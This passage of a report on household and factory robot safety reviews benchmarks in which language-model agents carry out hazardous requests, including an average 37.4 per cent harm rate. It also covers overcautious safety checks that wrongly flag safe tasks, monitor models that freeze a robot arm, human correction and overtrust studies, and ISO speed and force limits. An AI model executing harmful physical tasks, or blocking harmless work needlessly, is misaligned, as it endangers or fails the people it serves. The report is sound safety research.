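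The team measured whether people found an instruction undesirable, not only whether it could injure someone, so the score covers preferences as well as safety. But they settled disagreements by vote, so a constitution that matches the majority may still be wrong for a particular household, such as one where an elderly resident wants hot drinks only half full. An advantage of rules that people can read is that the residents could add that one themselves, but they would have to think of it first.

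A more serious problem is that these scores come from written answers, and the agents in LBJ-Bench gave good written answers too. In *EmbodiSafety*, Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that yes-or-no judgments don't adequately test whether a model makes safe decisions. Sermanet and colleagues propose a separate "safety brain" that would check each instruction before it reached the robot's body, but they didn't build it. In effect, it would put the risk question to a model every time, and LBJ-Bench suggests that models answer that question best.

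Chen and colleagues had a second model watch the scene and freeze the arm if the task seemed unsafe. It caught an average of 77 per cent of dangerous tasks across seven categories, including all the fire and electrical ones, and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of safe tasks. It caught none of the property hazards, such as throwing away a ring, perhaps because that looks harmless unless you know that the owner wants to keep the ring.

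Google DeepMind has since moved its tests closer to robot control. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) added questions about danger in videos and about a robot's own limits, such as how much weight each arm can carry. In July 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures whether a reasoning model refuses unsafe tool calls from a vision-language-action model and asks for human help when it is unsure. The company's newest such model can also halt a robot when a person comes close and resume once the area is clear, according to The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*. Halting protects the person even if the robot doesn't understand the request, but it wouldn't work for a task that requires the robot to be close to someone, such as handing them a cup.

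### Asking before acting

The LBJ-Bench agents could act or refuse, but couldn't ask a question. A person in their place would probably say, "The cat's in the way. Shall I move it?" Unlike robots that ask for better demonstrations, robots that ask about a request have to decide within seconds whether the words are clear enough to act on.

Models tend not to ask for clarification unless prompted. *CLARA* (2026) found that they overestimate how well they understand vague commands, often with results far from what the person wanted. Prompting them to ask specific questions made the results more consistent and closer to people's intentions, but the researchers have not yet extended the system to robots working in real environments.

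Several methods help a robot recognize when to ask for clarification. *PARAssist* (2026) describes one where a language model plans the same request several times, with the objects listed in a different order each time. If the plans differ, the request was probably ambiguous. Another method uses conformal prediction, which some robots also use to set safety margins around pedestrians. The user chooses a target success rate, and the robot uses its record on earlier tasks to decide which interpretations of the request to keep. With a higher target, it keeps more interpretations and needs to ask more often.

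The robot also has to choose a good question. If someone says "bring me a drink" and the fridge holds eight equally likely bottles, a question that splits them four and four provides one bit of information, and three such questions identify the right bottle. Asking about one particular bottle provides only about 0.54 bits. But a question about the small print on the labels might split the bottles evenly and still be impossible to answer from the sofa. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions* (2026) therefore weighs how much a question would narrow the choice against how easily people can answer it, and favours short questions about one visible attribute. In its experiments, the robot usually identified the right object, and people found the questions easy to answer.

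A robot that identifies the right bottle can still act unsafely. *SG-CoT* (2026) scores a robot on whether it asks when an instruction is ambiguous and on whether the final arrangement of objects matches the request. A robot asked to close the microwave would get full marks on the second measure even if it shut a cat inside, because the door would be closed. The instruction would also be unambiguous, since it is clear which door the person meant. To protect the cat, the robot has to ask because of what could go wrong, even when the instruction is clear.

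A robot that asked for confirmation whenever something could go wrong would soon become tiresome. If a household made 40 harmless requests a day, a robot with a check as cautious as the one in HazardArena would interrupt needlessly about four times. That check wrongly flagged a third of the safe tasks in its fire category, so someone who cooks a lot might learn to say yes without looking. A robot can ask less by remembering earlier answers, and *PARAssist* describes a system that fills in preferences from past conversations. But a remembered preference can be out of date or belong to somebody else. A robot that has learned that "tea" means very hot tea could serve it that way to a visiting grandchild.

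It would make sense for a household robot to choose between guessing and asking based on how serious a mistake would be. It could guess which mug someone wants and apologise if it was wrong, but ask every time before it puts medicine anywhere new.

### How much simulated accidents can show

Researchers can't let a robot burn people to measure how often it would. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of more than 500 works, identifies this as a basic limit on safety testing. In LBJ-Bench, no objects are hot or break, so "harm" means they ended up in a dangerous arrangement. Whether a hot pan beside a hand would cause a burn depends on the pan's temperature and how quickly the person pulled away.

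Agents may behave differently when they can tell that a scene isn't real. In Chang and colleagues' early runs, agents often called the baby a doll and carried on, so the researchers told them that everything in the images was real. But when Sun and colleagues used a real robot, six models refused 18 per cent of trials, compared with 19 per cent in simulation under the same type of control, so the simulation seems to have been a good guide to refusals at least.

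Accidents in a home would be less frequent than the harm rates, because most household requests are harmless. Suppose, for illustration, that one request in 1,000 involved a hazard like those in LBJ-Bench. At the average harm rate of 37.4 per cent, the robot would create a dangerous situation about once in every 2,700 requests, or once every three months in a household that made 30 requests a day. If only one request in 100,000 involved such a hazard, it would take about 24 years. Nobody has measured how often these hazards arise, and doing so would require robots that people use in their homes every day.

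### How many homes have a humanoid

Few homes so far have a robot that acts on spoken or written requests. Developers hope to sell humanoid robots, which have a head, arms and usually legs, for general housework. *What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) reports that about 2,500 humanoids shipped worldwide in 2024 and that forecasters expected around 82,000 in 2026. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* cites a Counterpoint Research count of just over 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, so about 44,000 more would have to ship in the last three months to meet the forecast. Theme parks, shops and other public venues accounted for most of the recent growth. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) quotes a robotics company founder who estimated that about 20,000 humanoids were installed worldwide in 2025 but only a few thousand were doing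 any work.

1X already sells its NEO humanoid robot for home use in the United States, for $20,000 or $499 a month, according to Hale (2026) in *Humanoid Robot Price 2026*. But the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра (2026) reports that a human operator wearing a virtual-reality headset controls NEO. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, says that NEO still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores.

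The best recent results come from another company, Figure, which tested its robots in 30 homes they hadn't been in before. Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that the robots completed 56 per cent of trials of tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds. A model trained without Figure's recordings of human behaviour completed 9 per cent. That is fast progress, but the LBJ-Bench and HazardArena results suggest that a robot's ability to do harm grows with its skill. Rachman and colleagues report that Jie Tan, a robotics director at Google DeepMind, now expects robots in daily life within five to ten years.

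Accident records from homes will be hard to interpret for a while because human operators sometimes steer the robots. If a NEO robot closes a microwave door on a cat while an operator is steering it, the operator made the mistake, and we can't learn from the accident how a model would have understood the request.

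## Whether the person can notice and correct the error

If the coffee robot comes too close, the person beside it can push it away, tell it to stop or press a button. This works as a safeguard only if the person notices the movement, understands what is wrong with it, decides to intervene, and acts before any harm is done. The robot then has to learn the right lesson from the correction.

To prevent an injury, a person only has to notice, decide and act in time. Suppose, for illustration, that they manage each step nine times in ten, independently of the others. They would then prevent about 73 per cent of injuries (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Correcting the robot's estimate takes all five steps, so at the same rate they would succeed about 59 per cent of the time. In practice, failures tend to happen together, since a person who is reading will miss several steps at once.

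### How far the arm travels first

In *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements* (1987), Helander, Karwan and Etherton divide a person's reaction into seeing the danger, deciding to stop the robot, and moving a hand to the button. They cite a 1984 experiment in which people pressed a button to raise a robot arm and it came towards them instead. People took 0.53 seconds on average to stop it, and a person two standard deviations slower would take 1.42 seconds. In their own pilot, nine men who knew the arm would sometimes overshoot reacted in about 0.25 seconds when it moved at 45 centimetres per second.

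An arm moving at 0.5 metres per second would cover these distances before the person pressed the button:

| Person's reaction | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Expecting an overshoot | 0.25 s | 0.13 m |
| Average when the arm came the wrong way | 0.53 s | 0.27 m |
| Somewhat slower than that average | 0.7 s | 0.35 m |
| Two standard deviations slower | 1.42 s | 0.71 m |

The arm also needs time to brake. The researchers in the 1984 work suggested that a worker programming an arm might have their face 20 to 30 centimetres from it, so 0.7 seconds would already be too long at this speed. The coffee robot's short path leaves only 15 centimetres.

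A better emergency stop button saves little time. In *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants*, Collins (1989) tested two button sizes in ten positions with 12 men. Moving a hand to the button took only 0.11 to 0.17 seconds on average, which suggests that people spend most of their reaction time seeing the danger and deciding what to do.

People at home would probably be slower. Collins told the men to expect frequent malfunctions and had them watch the robot from behind a barrier. The faults were also obvious, whereas a robot that has misread a preference moves smoothly along its planned path. At first, a path that will pass at 15 centimetres may look like one that will pass at 60. If the person can't tell them apart until the mug is 40 centimetres from its closest point, they have 0.8 seconds to react. Someone with an average reaction time could just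 manage that, but many others couldn't.

### Missed and late corrections

In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people supervised a robot arm as it put coloured shapes into matching holes. Each person watched 64 attempts and could push the arm whenever they thought it needed correcting. The researchers programmed the arm to succeed without help in 75 per cent of attempts for half the participants and 25 per cent for the rest.

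| | Good robot | Poor robot |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people didn't correct | 2.8% | 11.3% |
| Successes that people corrected needlessly | 9.8% | 2.0% |
| Path remaining at the first push (ordinary, efficient movement) | 14.2% | 4.6% |

The researchers had expected people to trust the good robot and therefore miss more of its failures. They suggest that people instead held it to a higher standard and gave the poor robot the benefit of the doubt.

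The late corrections are more worrying for safety than the missed ones. A push with 5 per cent of the path left is soon enough to get a square into the right hole. But a mug passes closest to a seated person somewhere in the middle of its path, so a push that late would come after the mug had passed them. People may well react sooner when something hot is coming towards them, but this experiment didn't test that.

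Some learning methods treat the absence of a correction as approval, which is least reliable when the robot makes the most mistakes. With the poor robot, each person left about 5 of the 48 failures and nearly all of the 16 successes uncorrected, so roughly a quarter of the uncorrected movements were failures. The same calculation gives about 1 per cent for the good robot. The paper reports 4.1 and 7.1 per cent respectively, which is hard to reconcile with its other figures.

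### Reluctance to intervene

Even someone who notices the danger may hesitate to stop the robot. *Somatic Safety* (2025) describes a dancer moving with a robot arm while another woman held the stop button. The woman worried about spoiling the dancer's fun, but she pressed the button when the arm came close to the dancer's thigh. She remembered thinking, "my God, I haven't pressed it properly".

Helander and colleagues explain this kind of hesitation in terms of the downsides of intervening. Workers under pressure to keep a production line moving need to be surer of the danger before they stop the robot, so they miss more real dangers. At home, intervening may only be awkward. *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* (Stiber, Taylor and Huang, 2025) describes an experiment in which one participant felt uncomfortable telling a robot it had done something wrong. Another hadn't planned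 to report a mistake because they doubted that the robot could fix it.

### Trusting a robot that has made mistakes

The best-known experiment on overtrust (trusting a robot more than its performance justifies) involved a staged fire. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes how 42 volunteers, mostly students, followed a robot to a conference room. For some, the robot first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. For others, it stopped and an experimenter said it had broken down. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm, and the robot pointed to an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked door the volunteers had entered through.

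Everyone followed the robot, no matter how badly it had performed earlier. People questioned its directions only when it made obvious errors during the emergency, and even then some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

Following the robot to the back exit wasn't clearly a mistake, though, because there was an exit there. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* also points out that the share of people who follow a robot reflects both its usefulness and their trust in it. In the team's earlier simulations, people had not followed a robot that made mistakes. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that people in danger may be readier to hand responsibility to a robot. But when *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments*, a preregistered study, repeated a physical evacuation experiment in virtual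 reality, exit choices, evacuation times and levels of trust closely matched those in the original.

Newer experiments have found that people overtrust robots even when there is no emergency. In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), a home healthcare robot contradicted what people remembered. Many were still likely to follow its recommendation even when they suspected a malfunction or outside interference, whether the robot communicated with high or low transparency.

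An attentive manner can also preserve people's trust in a robot that performs poorly. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (Manor, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), 80 students searched for cubes outdoors with a robotic dog that a hidden researcher controlled. The attentive version followed them, danced when they found a useful cube and lowered its head when they didn't. Students trusted the abilities of an attentive robot that searched badly about as much as those of a highly competent one, but their trust was substantially lower when the robot was both inattentive and bad at searching. A household robot that reacts warmly to every push could keep its owner's trust without learning anything from the pushes.

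Overtrust alone doesn't explain other results. *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024) tested robots that made deliberate mistakes while bathing or feeding people. Younger adults' trust fell in both tasks. It recovered during bathing even though the mistakes continued, but stayed low during feeding. Older adults' trust in the feeding robot didn't change significantly. In *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction*, trust fell after an error-free run (p = 0.018) and rose after a failure (p = 0.008).

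People's trust evidently depends on the task, the stakes and the robot's behaviour, so designers can't assume that a few mistakes will make people watch it more closely. Following advice and answering a trust questionnaire are also different from stopping a robot arm that is coming towards you.

### People who make up for the mistake

People can hide a robot's mistake by working around it. In the diamond-collecting game that Pandya and colleagues ran, teams scored highest with the robot that made no predictions, but people also reported changing their own goals most often with it. A developer who checked only the scores would have missed these changes.

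Someone sitting near the coffee robot might do the same by leaning back whenever the mug comes past. Suppose a stool blocks the longer path for three trips, so the arm passes at 15 centimetres each time and the person never pushes it. The robot starts out thinking they are equally likely to be cautious or relaxed. It assumes that a cautious person would push on 90 per cent of such trips and a relaxed one on 2 per cent. After three trips without a push, it calculates the probability that they are cautious as:

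0.1³ / (0.1³ + 0.98³) ≈ 0.1%

In fact, cautious people like this one lean back seven times out of ten and push only three. If the robot had allowed for that, it would have calculated:

0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.98³) ≈ 27%

When someone moves the stool, the first robot takes the short path again. The second goes round because it thinks the person is more than about 26 per cent likely to be cautious, which is the threshold from the earlier example. The person behaved the same way with both robots, but the first mistook their leaning back for contentment.

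### Detecting mistakes from faces and speech

Robots may be able to use reactions that people don't intend as corrections. Stiber and colleagues built a system that monitors facial expressions and speech for signs that something has gone wrong. If a person's expression suggests a mistake for more than half of a four-second period, and the robot's arm has moved recently, the robot pauses and asks something like "Is everything going according to plan?" People also react to robot errors with gaze and posture, but the system doesn't use those signals.

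The researchers tested the new system with 28 people who assembled a bench and packed objects with a robot arm. Half used this system, and half used one that responded only when people reported a mistake aloud.

| | Faces, speech and reports | Reports only |
|---|---|---|
| Average delay in assembly | 8.98 s | 11.22 s |
| Average delay in packing | 4.78 s | 6.74 s |
| Errors detected in assembly | 100% | 100% |
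| Errors detected in packing | 100% | 91.7% |

Both differences in delay were statistically significant (p = 0.002 and p = 0.048). The new system made 38.5 per cent of its detections in assembly and 53.8 per cent in packing from people's facial and spoken reactions. People reported the other errors themselves. They also reported these sooner than people using the other system did, perhaps because the robot's questions encouraged them to speak up.

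Participants had little reason to hurry, since the planned errors were things like fetching the wrong pipe or putting nuts in a box for office supplies. But the system would need more than two seconds of facial reaction even from a frightened person, and an arm moving at 0.5 metres per second could travel a metre in that time. The system is therefore better suited to helping a robot learn from a close pass than to preventing one. The researchers also excluded anyone who hadn't noticed an error, and someone absorbed in a book would show no reaction for the camera to detect.

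### What the moment of a push reveals

When someone does push the robot, the timing can help it work out why. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, analysed 3,585 corrections by 120 people supervising the shape-placing arm. They combined the moment when each person took hold of the arm with where they held it and which way they first moved it:

P(goal) ∝ P(timing if that is the goal)^0.8 × P(start of push if that is the goal)^0.2

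The same idea could apply to preferences. Suppose someone grabs the coffee robot's arm just as it turns towards them and pulls it down and away. Based on the direction alone, the probability that they mean "carry it lower" is 60 per cent, and the probability that they mean "keep away from me" is 40 per cent. But the timing also matters. People who want the robot to keep away have an 8 per cent chance of grabbing it at that moment, compared with 2 per cent for people who want it to carry the coffee lower. With the timing included, the formula raises the probability of "keep away from me" from 40 to 73 per cent, before the person has finished moving the arm.

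In the researchers' tests, adding timing improved the robot's early guesses about the goal for corrections made in the first 90 per cent of the path. When they included later corrections too, timing made the guesses worse, because by then people's hands were usually already close to the goal. Timing also added nothing once a person had finished the push and let go. The researchers used only recordings, so they have not shown that a robot can use this information while somebody is holding its arm.

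Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, instead turn each correction into a series of comparisons. They rank each point on the corrected path after the push above the matching point on the robot's planned path. They also rank each moment before the push below the previous one, assuming that the person became steadily less satisfied until they intervened. The study used 876 corrections from the same group of 120 people. The table gives results from the runs that the researchers used to choose their final models.

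| Source of the comparisons | Error in inferring the goal (0 is perfect) | Average error in forecasting the push |
|---|---|---|
| Before the push | 0.159 | 0.94 s |
| After the push | 0.073 | 1.18 s |

Combining the two sources worked well for both purposes, including with people whose corrections the software hadn't learned from. When the scoring function was a weighted sum of features, the error in inferring the goal from comparisons after the push was 1.574, over 20 times as large as when it was a small neural network.

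A robot that could forecast a push might slow down before the person had to act. However, the forecasts covered only movements that somebody corrected, and the software already knew the true goal. A robot moving at 0.5 metres per second would also travel 47 centimetres during a forecast error of 0.94 seconds. The researchers have not yet used the learned scores to control a robot.

Late pushes could also lead this method to learn the wrong preference. The 876 corrections were only those made in the first 90 per cent of the movement, so about three quarters of all corrections came in the last tenth. Suppose someone pushes the coffee robot's arm only after the mug has passed them and is moving away. The method assumes that every moment before the push was worse than the last, so it would count moving away as worse than passing close. The robot might then learn to stay near the person, which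 is what they were objecting to.

### Who can't correct the robot

The people in these experiments were unusually well placed to intervene. Collins's volunteers were men aged 21 to 30. The 60 people who supervised the shape-placing robot had to be able to stand for up to an hour, and their only job was to watch it. Intervening would be harder for a parent holding a baby, someone with their back to the robot, a visitor who doesn't know where the stop button is, and many people with limited movement or speech. Someone with a poor memory may be especially likely to believe a robot that contradicts them. A young child may not recognise the danger.

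People who are least able to correct a robot may also need the most protection. If a robot learns only from corrections, it will adapt best to confident adults who can push it and explain themselves. In a shared kitchen, it could learn to suit the person who pushes it most and carry hot drinks too close to a grandparent who never pushes it.

### After the stop button

A stop button can prevent an injury without changing what the robot has inferred. If the coffee robot has a weight of 0.5 on clearance, pressing stop halts the arm but leaves the weight at 0.5. When somebody restarts the robot in the same room, it takes the same path.

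Engineers could have the robot treat the stop as evidence, but a stop carries less information than a push because it has no direction. The person may have thought the mug was too close, moving too fast or tilted too far, or may have seen a child run into the room. If the robot guesses the reason, it could learn a false preference, as it can from a push it misinterprets. It would be safer for the robot to stay stopped until it has asked what was wrong, and to show its new path before moving again. If the person can't answer, the robot should at least keep further away and move more slowly than before.

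## What speed and force limits prevent in factories and warehouses

A factory safety engineer could argue that a robot can't seriously hurt anyone, even if it misreads what they want, as long as a separate controller keeps it slow near people, stops it before it reaches them, or limits how hard it can press. The controller works regardless of why the planner chose a movement. It also doesn't rely on the person noticing the danger, so it protects someone who is reading or can't reach the stop button.

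Speed and force limits in factories are meant to prevent injuries from collisions. When they do, a robot that misreads people's preferences may waste their time and annoy them, but it doesn't injure them. The limits offer much less protection from hazards that don't depend on how fast or hard the robot moves, and from robots that fall over when they lose power.

### Stopping before contact

Speed and separation monitoring keeps a moving robot at a distance. Sensors track where the person is, and the robot slows or stops if they come closer than a calculated minimum. The usual formula comes from ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots* (2016), a technical specification better known as ISO/TS 15066:

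S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

Here S_h is how far the person could move before the robot has stopped, S_r is how far the robot travels before it reacts, and S_s is how far it travels while braking. C allows for a person's reach, and the two Z terms allow for errors in measuring where the person and the robot are. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* rewrites the formula using speeds and times:

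S = (v_r + v_h) × t_react + (v_r/2 + v_h) × t_stop + C + Z_d + Z_r

The robot's speed is v_r and the person's is v_h. The second term halves the robot's speed because an arm that brakes steadily to a stop averages half its starting speed.

Suppose an arm moves at 0.5 metres per second and a worker walks towards it at 1.6. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm then takes 0.3 seconds to stop. With 0.2 metres for reach and 0.05 for measurement errors, the minimum is:

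S = 2.1 × 0.1 + 1.85 × 0.3 + 0.25 ≈ 1.02 metres

Under this rule, the coffee robot couldn't complete either of its paths, which pass 0.15 and 0.6 metres from the person. If the system treated the person as sitting still, v_h would be zero and the minimum would fall to about 0.38 metres. The robot could then complete path B, but on path A it would stop before it got close. It would still have the wrong weight on clearance and still choose path A, but the result would be a late coffee. (Treating the person as still is a forecast, of course, and they may stand up.)

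The formula also limits how much a robot can speed up for a worker who wants it to hurry, because people must stay further away from a faster robot. If the arm moves at 1 metre per second and takes twice as long to stop, the minimum distance rises to 1.77 metres.

*Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* explains that engineers have to calculate the minimum distance using worst-case reaction times and allow for hardware faults. If the software in the example usually reacts in 0.1 seconds but occasionally needs 0.4, the minimum distance has to grow by 63 centimetres. The framework leaves out the braking distance because it is meant to slow the robot early enough that it never has to stop. Leaving it out would shorten the example's minimum distance by only 7.5 centimetres, but it shows that systems described as compliant don't all calculate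 that distance the same way.

Engineers also have to decide what counts as part of the robot. *Safety considerations for autonomous, modular robotics in aerospace manufacturing* includes the tool and any parts attached to it when calculating the space the robot might sweep through as it stops. Otherwise, an arm holding a long rail could stop at the right distance from a person but still hit them with the end of the rail.

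### Limiting the force of contact

A robot that hands parts to people can't stay a metre away from them. Power and force limiting allows contact but restricts how hard it can be. The limits differ between a steady squeeze, which traps part of the body against something, and a brief knock from which the body can recoil. The 2016 specification gives these limits for a steady squeeze, in newtons (10 newtons is roughly the weight of a kilogram):

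| Part of the body | Maximum force |
|---|---|
| Face | 65 N |
| Abdomen | 110 N |
| Chest | 140 N |
| Hands and fingers | 140 N |
| Thighs and knees | 220 N |

The specification doubles the force limit for brief knocks to the chest and hands, but not to the face. It sets separate limits on pressure. The committee expected the values to change in future editions, according to a note in BSI's *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots* (2016), the British edition of the specification.

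Engineers can turn a force limit into a speed limit by treating the body as a spring. In a simple version, which assumes that the person doesn't move backwards, the peak force is:

F = v × √(m × k)

Here v is the robot's speed, m is the mass that acts in the collision, and k is the stiffness of the body part. Suppose the moving parts of the robot's arm have an effective mass of 4 kilograms and the chest has a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre. To keep the force below 280 newtons, the arm can move at no more than 280 / √100,000, or about 0.89 metres per second. If it picks up a 5-kilogram casting, the limit falls to about 0.59 metres per second.

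These limits apply whatever the robot has inferred, but they don't adjust for people who are easier to hurt, such as a worker with a healing wrist who needs a limit much lower than 140 newtons for that hand.

### Which document applies now

ISO moved most of the requirements of ISO/TS 15066 into ISO 10218-2:2025, the part of the factory standard that covers complete robot applications. Anyone who claims to meet the standard must follow its normative annex on separation distance, while its informative annex on contact limits offers guidance. The first part of the standard, which covers the robot itself, now includes a test of the maximum force that some robots can exert, according to ANSI, the American standards institute.

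ISO last confirmed the 2016 specification in 2022 and still lists it as current, but marks it for revision. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports that it will eventually become a separate standard. For now, a company designing a new factory application would start with the 2025 standard, while researchers often still cite the older specification.

Both documents are for industrial robots. The 2025 standard is written for workplaces where the people nearby are working adults and the public can't walk in, so restaurants can't rely on it for their robots. Even in factories, ISO excludes the hazards of moving a robot on a mobile platform and of handling loads such as molten metal or acid.

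### What a slow, gentle robot can still do

Force limits alone don't protect people from sharp objects. A robot that presses on a hand with 140 newtons exerts 35 newtons per square centimetre through a pad of 4 square centimetres, but 2,800 newtons per square centimetre through a screwdriver tip of 0.05 square centimetres. A pressure limit would prevent this only if the controller has correct information about what the gripper is holding and which end is sticking out.

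Speed and force limits do not by themselves prevent burns from hot parts or hot coffee. A robot that wrongly infers that a worker wants parts straight from the furnace could hand them over while staying within every limit.

A load can do more harm when dropped than when carried slowly. A 5-kilogram casting that a robot moves at 0.25 metres per second has about 0.16 joules of kinetic energy, which is harmless. If the robot drops it from one metre, it lands with about 49 joules, some 300 times as much. A misread preference could easily cause such a drop. A robot that wrongly infers that a worker likes quick handovers might open its gripper before the worker has a firm hold.

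Awkward postures cause injury gradually. Suppose a robot learns from a tall worker to hold parts at 1.3 metres, then does the same for a shorter colleague on the next shift. The colleague has to raise their arms 400 times a day, though no single movement breaks a speed or force limit. The 2016 specification mentions better posture as a possible benefit of working with robots, but that benefit depends on the robot holding the part where each person needs it.

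The 2025 ISO standard addresses these hazards with separate requirements for the shape and surfaces of tools, temperature, falling objects and ergonomics. The integrator, the company that installs the robot, has to assess the whole application, including the workpieces and the program for the task. The engineer's reply is incomplete because it relies only on speed, distance and force.

A robot that keeps learning can also stop doing what the integrator assessed. For example, the integrator may have approved the robot to hand over tools handle first, and a worker may later teach it to turn them round. A sensible rule would let the robot learn only within a range the integrator has checked, and require a new assessment for anything outside it.

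### A checked layer under a planner that learns

Some researchers combine a planner that adapts to each person with a safety controller that restricts the robot's movements. *Text2Interaction* (Thumm, Agia and colleagues, 2024) does this for requests like "hand me the screwdriver with the handle pointing towards me". A large language model turns the request into a sequence of actions. It also writes short programs that score how well each movement fits the request, and sets the safety controller's parameters.

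The planner then looks for movements with the highest value of:

F₁ × Q₁ × F₂ × Q₂ × …

F is the estimated probability that a movement suits the person, and Q is the probability that the robot can carry it out. Many earlier systems added such scores instead of multiplying them. Suppose one plan has F = 1 and Q = 0.1, and another has 0.5 for both. Adding ranks the first plan higher (1.1 to 1.0), although the robot will probably fail to carry it out, while multiplying ranks the second higher (0.25 to 0.1).

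The controller handles safety, which neither number measures. It has three modes: the first guarantees that the robot stops before any contact, the second allows contact at low speed, and the third makes the arm yield when it touches someone.

Controllers of the first kind typically calculate every place the person could reach in the next fraction of a second, and every place the robot could occupy if it made its next movement and then braked. The robot may make the movement only if the two regions don't overlap. Otherwise, it carries out the braking manoeuvre checked a moment earlier. The robot therefore always has a checked way to stop, whatever movement the planner proposes.

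Such a proof still depends on several assumptions. The sensors must detect the person and measure their position within a known error. The person must not move faster than the software assumes, and the brakes must work as modelled. In modes that permit contact, someone must also have established that contact at that speed is harmless with whatever the robot is holding.

The most interesting assumption in *Text2Interaction* is that the controller has the right settings. The researchers defined these for different levels of experience:

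| Setting | Maximum joint speed | Maximum speed on contact |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 14° per second | 0.05 m/s |
| Intermediate | 23° per second | 0.15 m/s |
| Expert | 115° per second | 0.20 m/s |

In normal use, the language model chooses both the mode and the setting, so a misread preference can affect the safety layer. If a visitor says "quickly, please" and the model responds by choosing the expert setting, the robot may touch them at four times the beginner speed, with 16 times the kinetic energy. The model has to choose from a fixed list, which limits the damage. That is a good design if every option on the list is safe for everyone who might be there.

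In an example from Thumm and colleagues, someone says, "I do not want to get hit by the tip of the screwdriver." The system could choose the mode that stops before contact, and the tip's direction would then matter less. Or it could allow slow contact and write a program that keeps the tip facing away from the person. Protection would then depend on a program that a language model has just written. If the program has the screwdriver's direction backwards, the robot could push the tip into somebody at 0.15 metres per second and remain within its limit.

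A robot could safely tighten its speed and force limits at any time in response to people's preferences, but it would be better to require a decision from someone responsible for the workplace before it loosens them.

The researchers tested the system with 18 people, 16 of whom had experience in robotics. A real robot arm handed them a screwdriver, first with a planner that considered only whether the task would succeed, then with *Text2Interaction*. Ninety-four per cent preferred *Text2Interaction*, and 83 per cent agreed that it took account of their preferences. When the participants chose their own controller setting, half picked intermediate, half picked expert and none picked beginner. This may reflect their experience with robots, and warehouse staff might choose differently.

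In 15 simulated tasks, the system also followed people's instructions more closely than two simpler planners. It had trouble with vague requests such as putting something "as far left as possible". When a request was unlike any of its examples, the language model tended to output a made-up solution instead of returning nothing. Each query took about 29 seconds, which is too slow for a worker to correct a movement already under way. The study measured people's opinions of the robot, not the forces on them, and the case for the robot's safety rests on the proof and its assumptions.

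### Learning how somebody likes to assemble things

In shared assembly, preferences are often about who does which task and in what order. Thumm and colleagues cite several systems that use such preferences to divide tasks between a person and a robot. One worker may want to fit the heavy parts first, while another may prefer to finish everything that needs one tool before switching to another. A robot that predicts the order can bring the next part before the worker asks for it.

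Demonstrating a whole assembly takes a long time, so a robot can instead learn from a short sample task. For example, the worker builds a small bracket and makes three choices about what to do next. Suppose a "heavy parts first" person would make each of those choices with a probability of 80 per cent, and a "same tool" person with a probability of 40 per cent. If the robot starts out treating the two as equally likely, it calculates the probability that this worker likes heavy parts first as:

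0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.4³) ≈ 89%

The robot then uses the same preference to predict the order of the full assembly. Even if it has identified the right type of worker, its best guess at each comparable choice will be wrong about one time in five. Over 40 such choices, it would bring the wrong part about eight times.

The safety engineer's reply works best in factories and warehouses. If a robot brings the wrong part but moves at a safe speed and stops when a hand is in the way, the worker loses a few seconds. The robot can also learn from its mistake at the next step.

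But like other demonstrations, the sample task may leave out the preferences that matter for injury. Assembling a bracket from light parts doesn't show how high the worker wants a 12-kilogram housing held, or how they want to be handed a sharp panel. People may also change the order they work in when they get tired, and a two-minute sample is too short to tire them. A short task with one heavy part and one awkward handover would be more useful than a longer task with neither.

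### What the accident records list

Official records show that industrial robots kill and injure people. Researchers at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health searched federal records of fatal workplace injuries and found 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015, or about 2.5 a year. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* reports 27 to 49 accidents a year in South Korea that injured operators.

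The recorded causes of robot injuries are mostly mechanical or organisational. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* cites US injury data showing that pinching and pinning are among the most common ways stationary robots hurt people. A 1987 study found that line workers were at greatest risk, followed by maintenance workers and programmers, and attributed most injuries to poor workplace design and human error.

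A death in 1984 is typical of the cases that investigators could explain. According to *Novel Robotic Arm Working-Area AI Protection System*, a die-casting operator with 15 years' experience died when the back of a hydraulic robot trapped him against a steel safety bar. He had taken a one-week robotics course three weeks earlier. The robot moved castings from one machine to another, and nothing in the account suggests that it inferred what he wanted.

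None of these sources traces an accident to a misread preference. This is only weak evidence that such misreadings are safe, because hardly any of the robots involved can have been learning preferences. If one in 1,000 Korean factory robots had learned from its operators and been as dangerous as the others, we would expect about 0.4 of the 369 accidents between 2009 and 2019 to involve such a robot, so finding none would be unsurprising.

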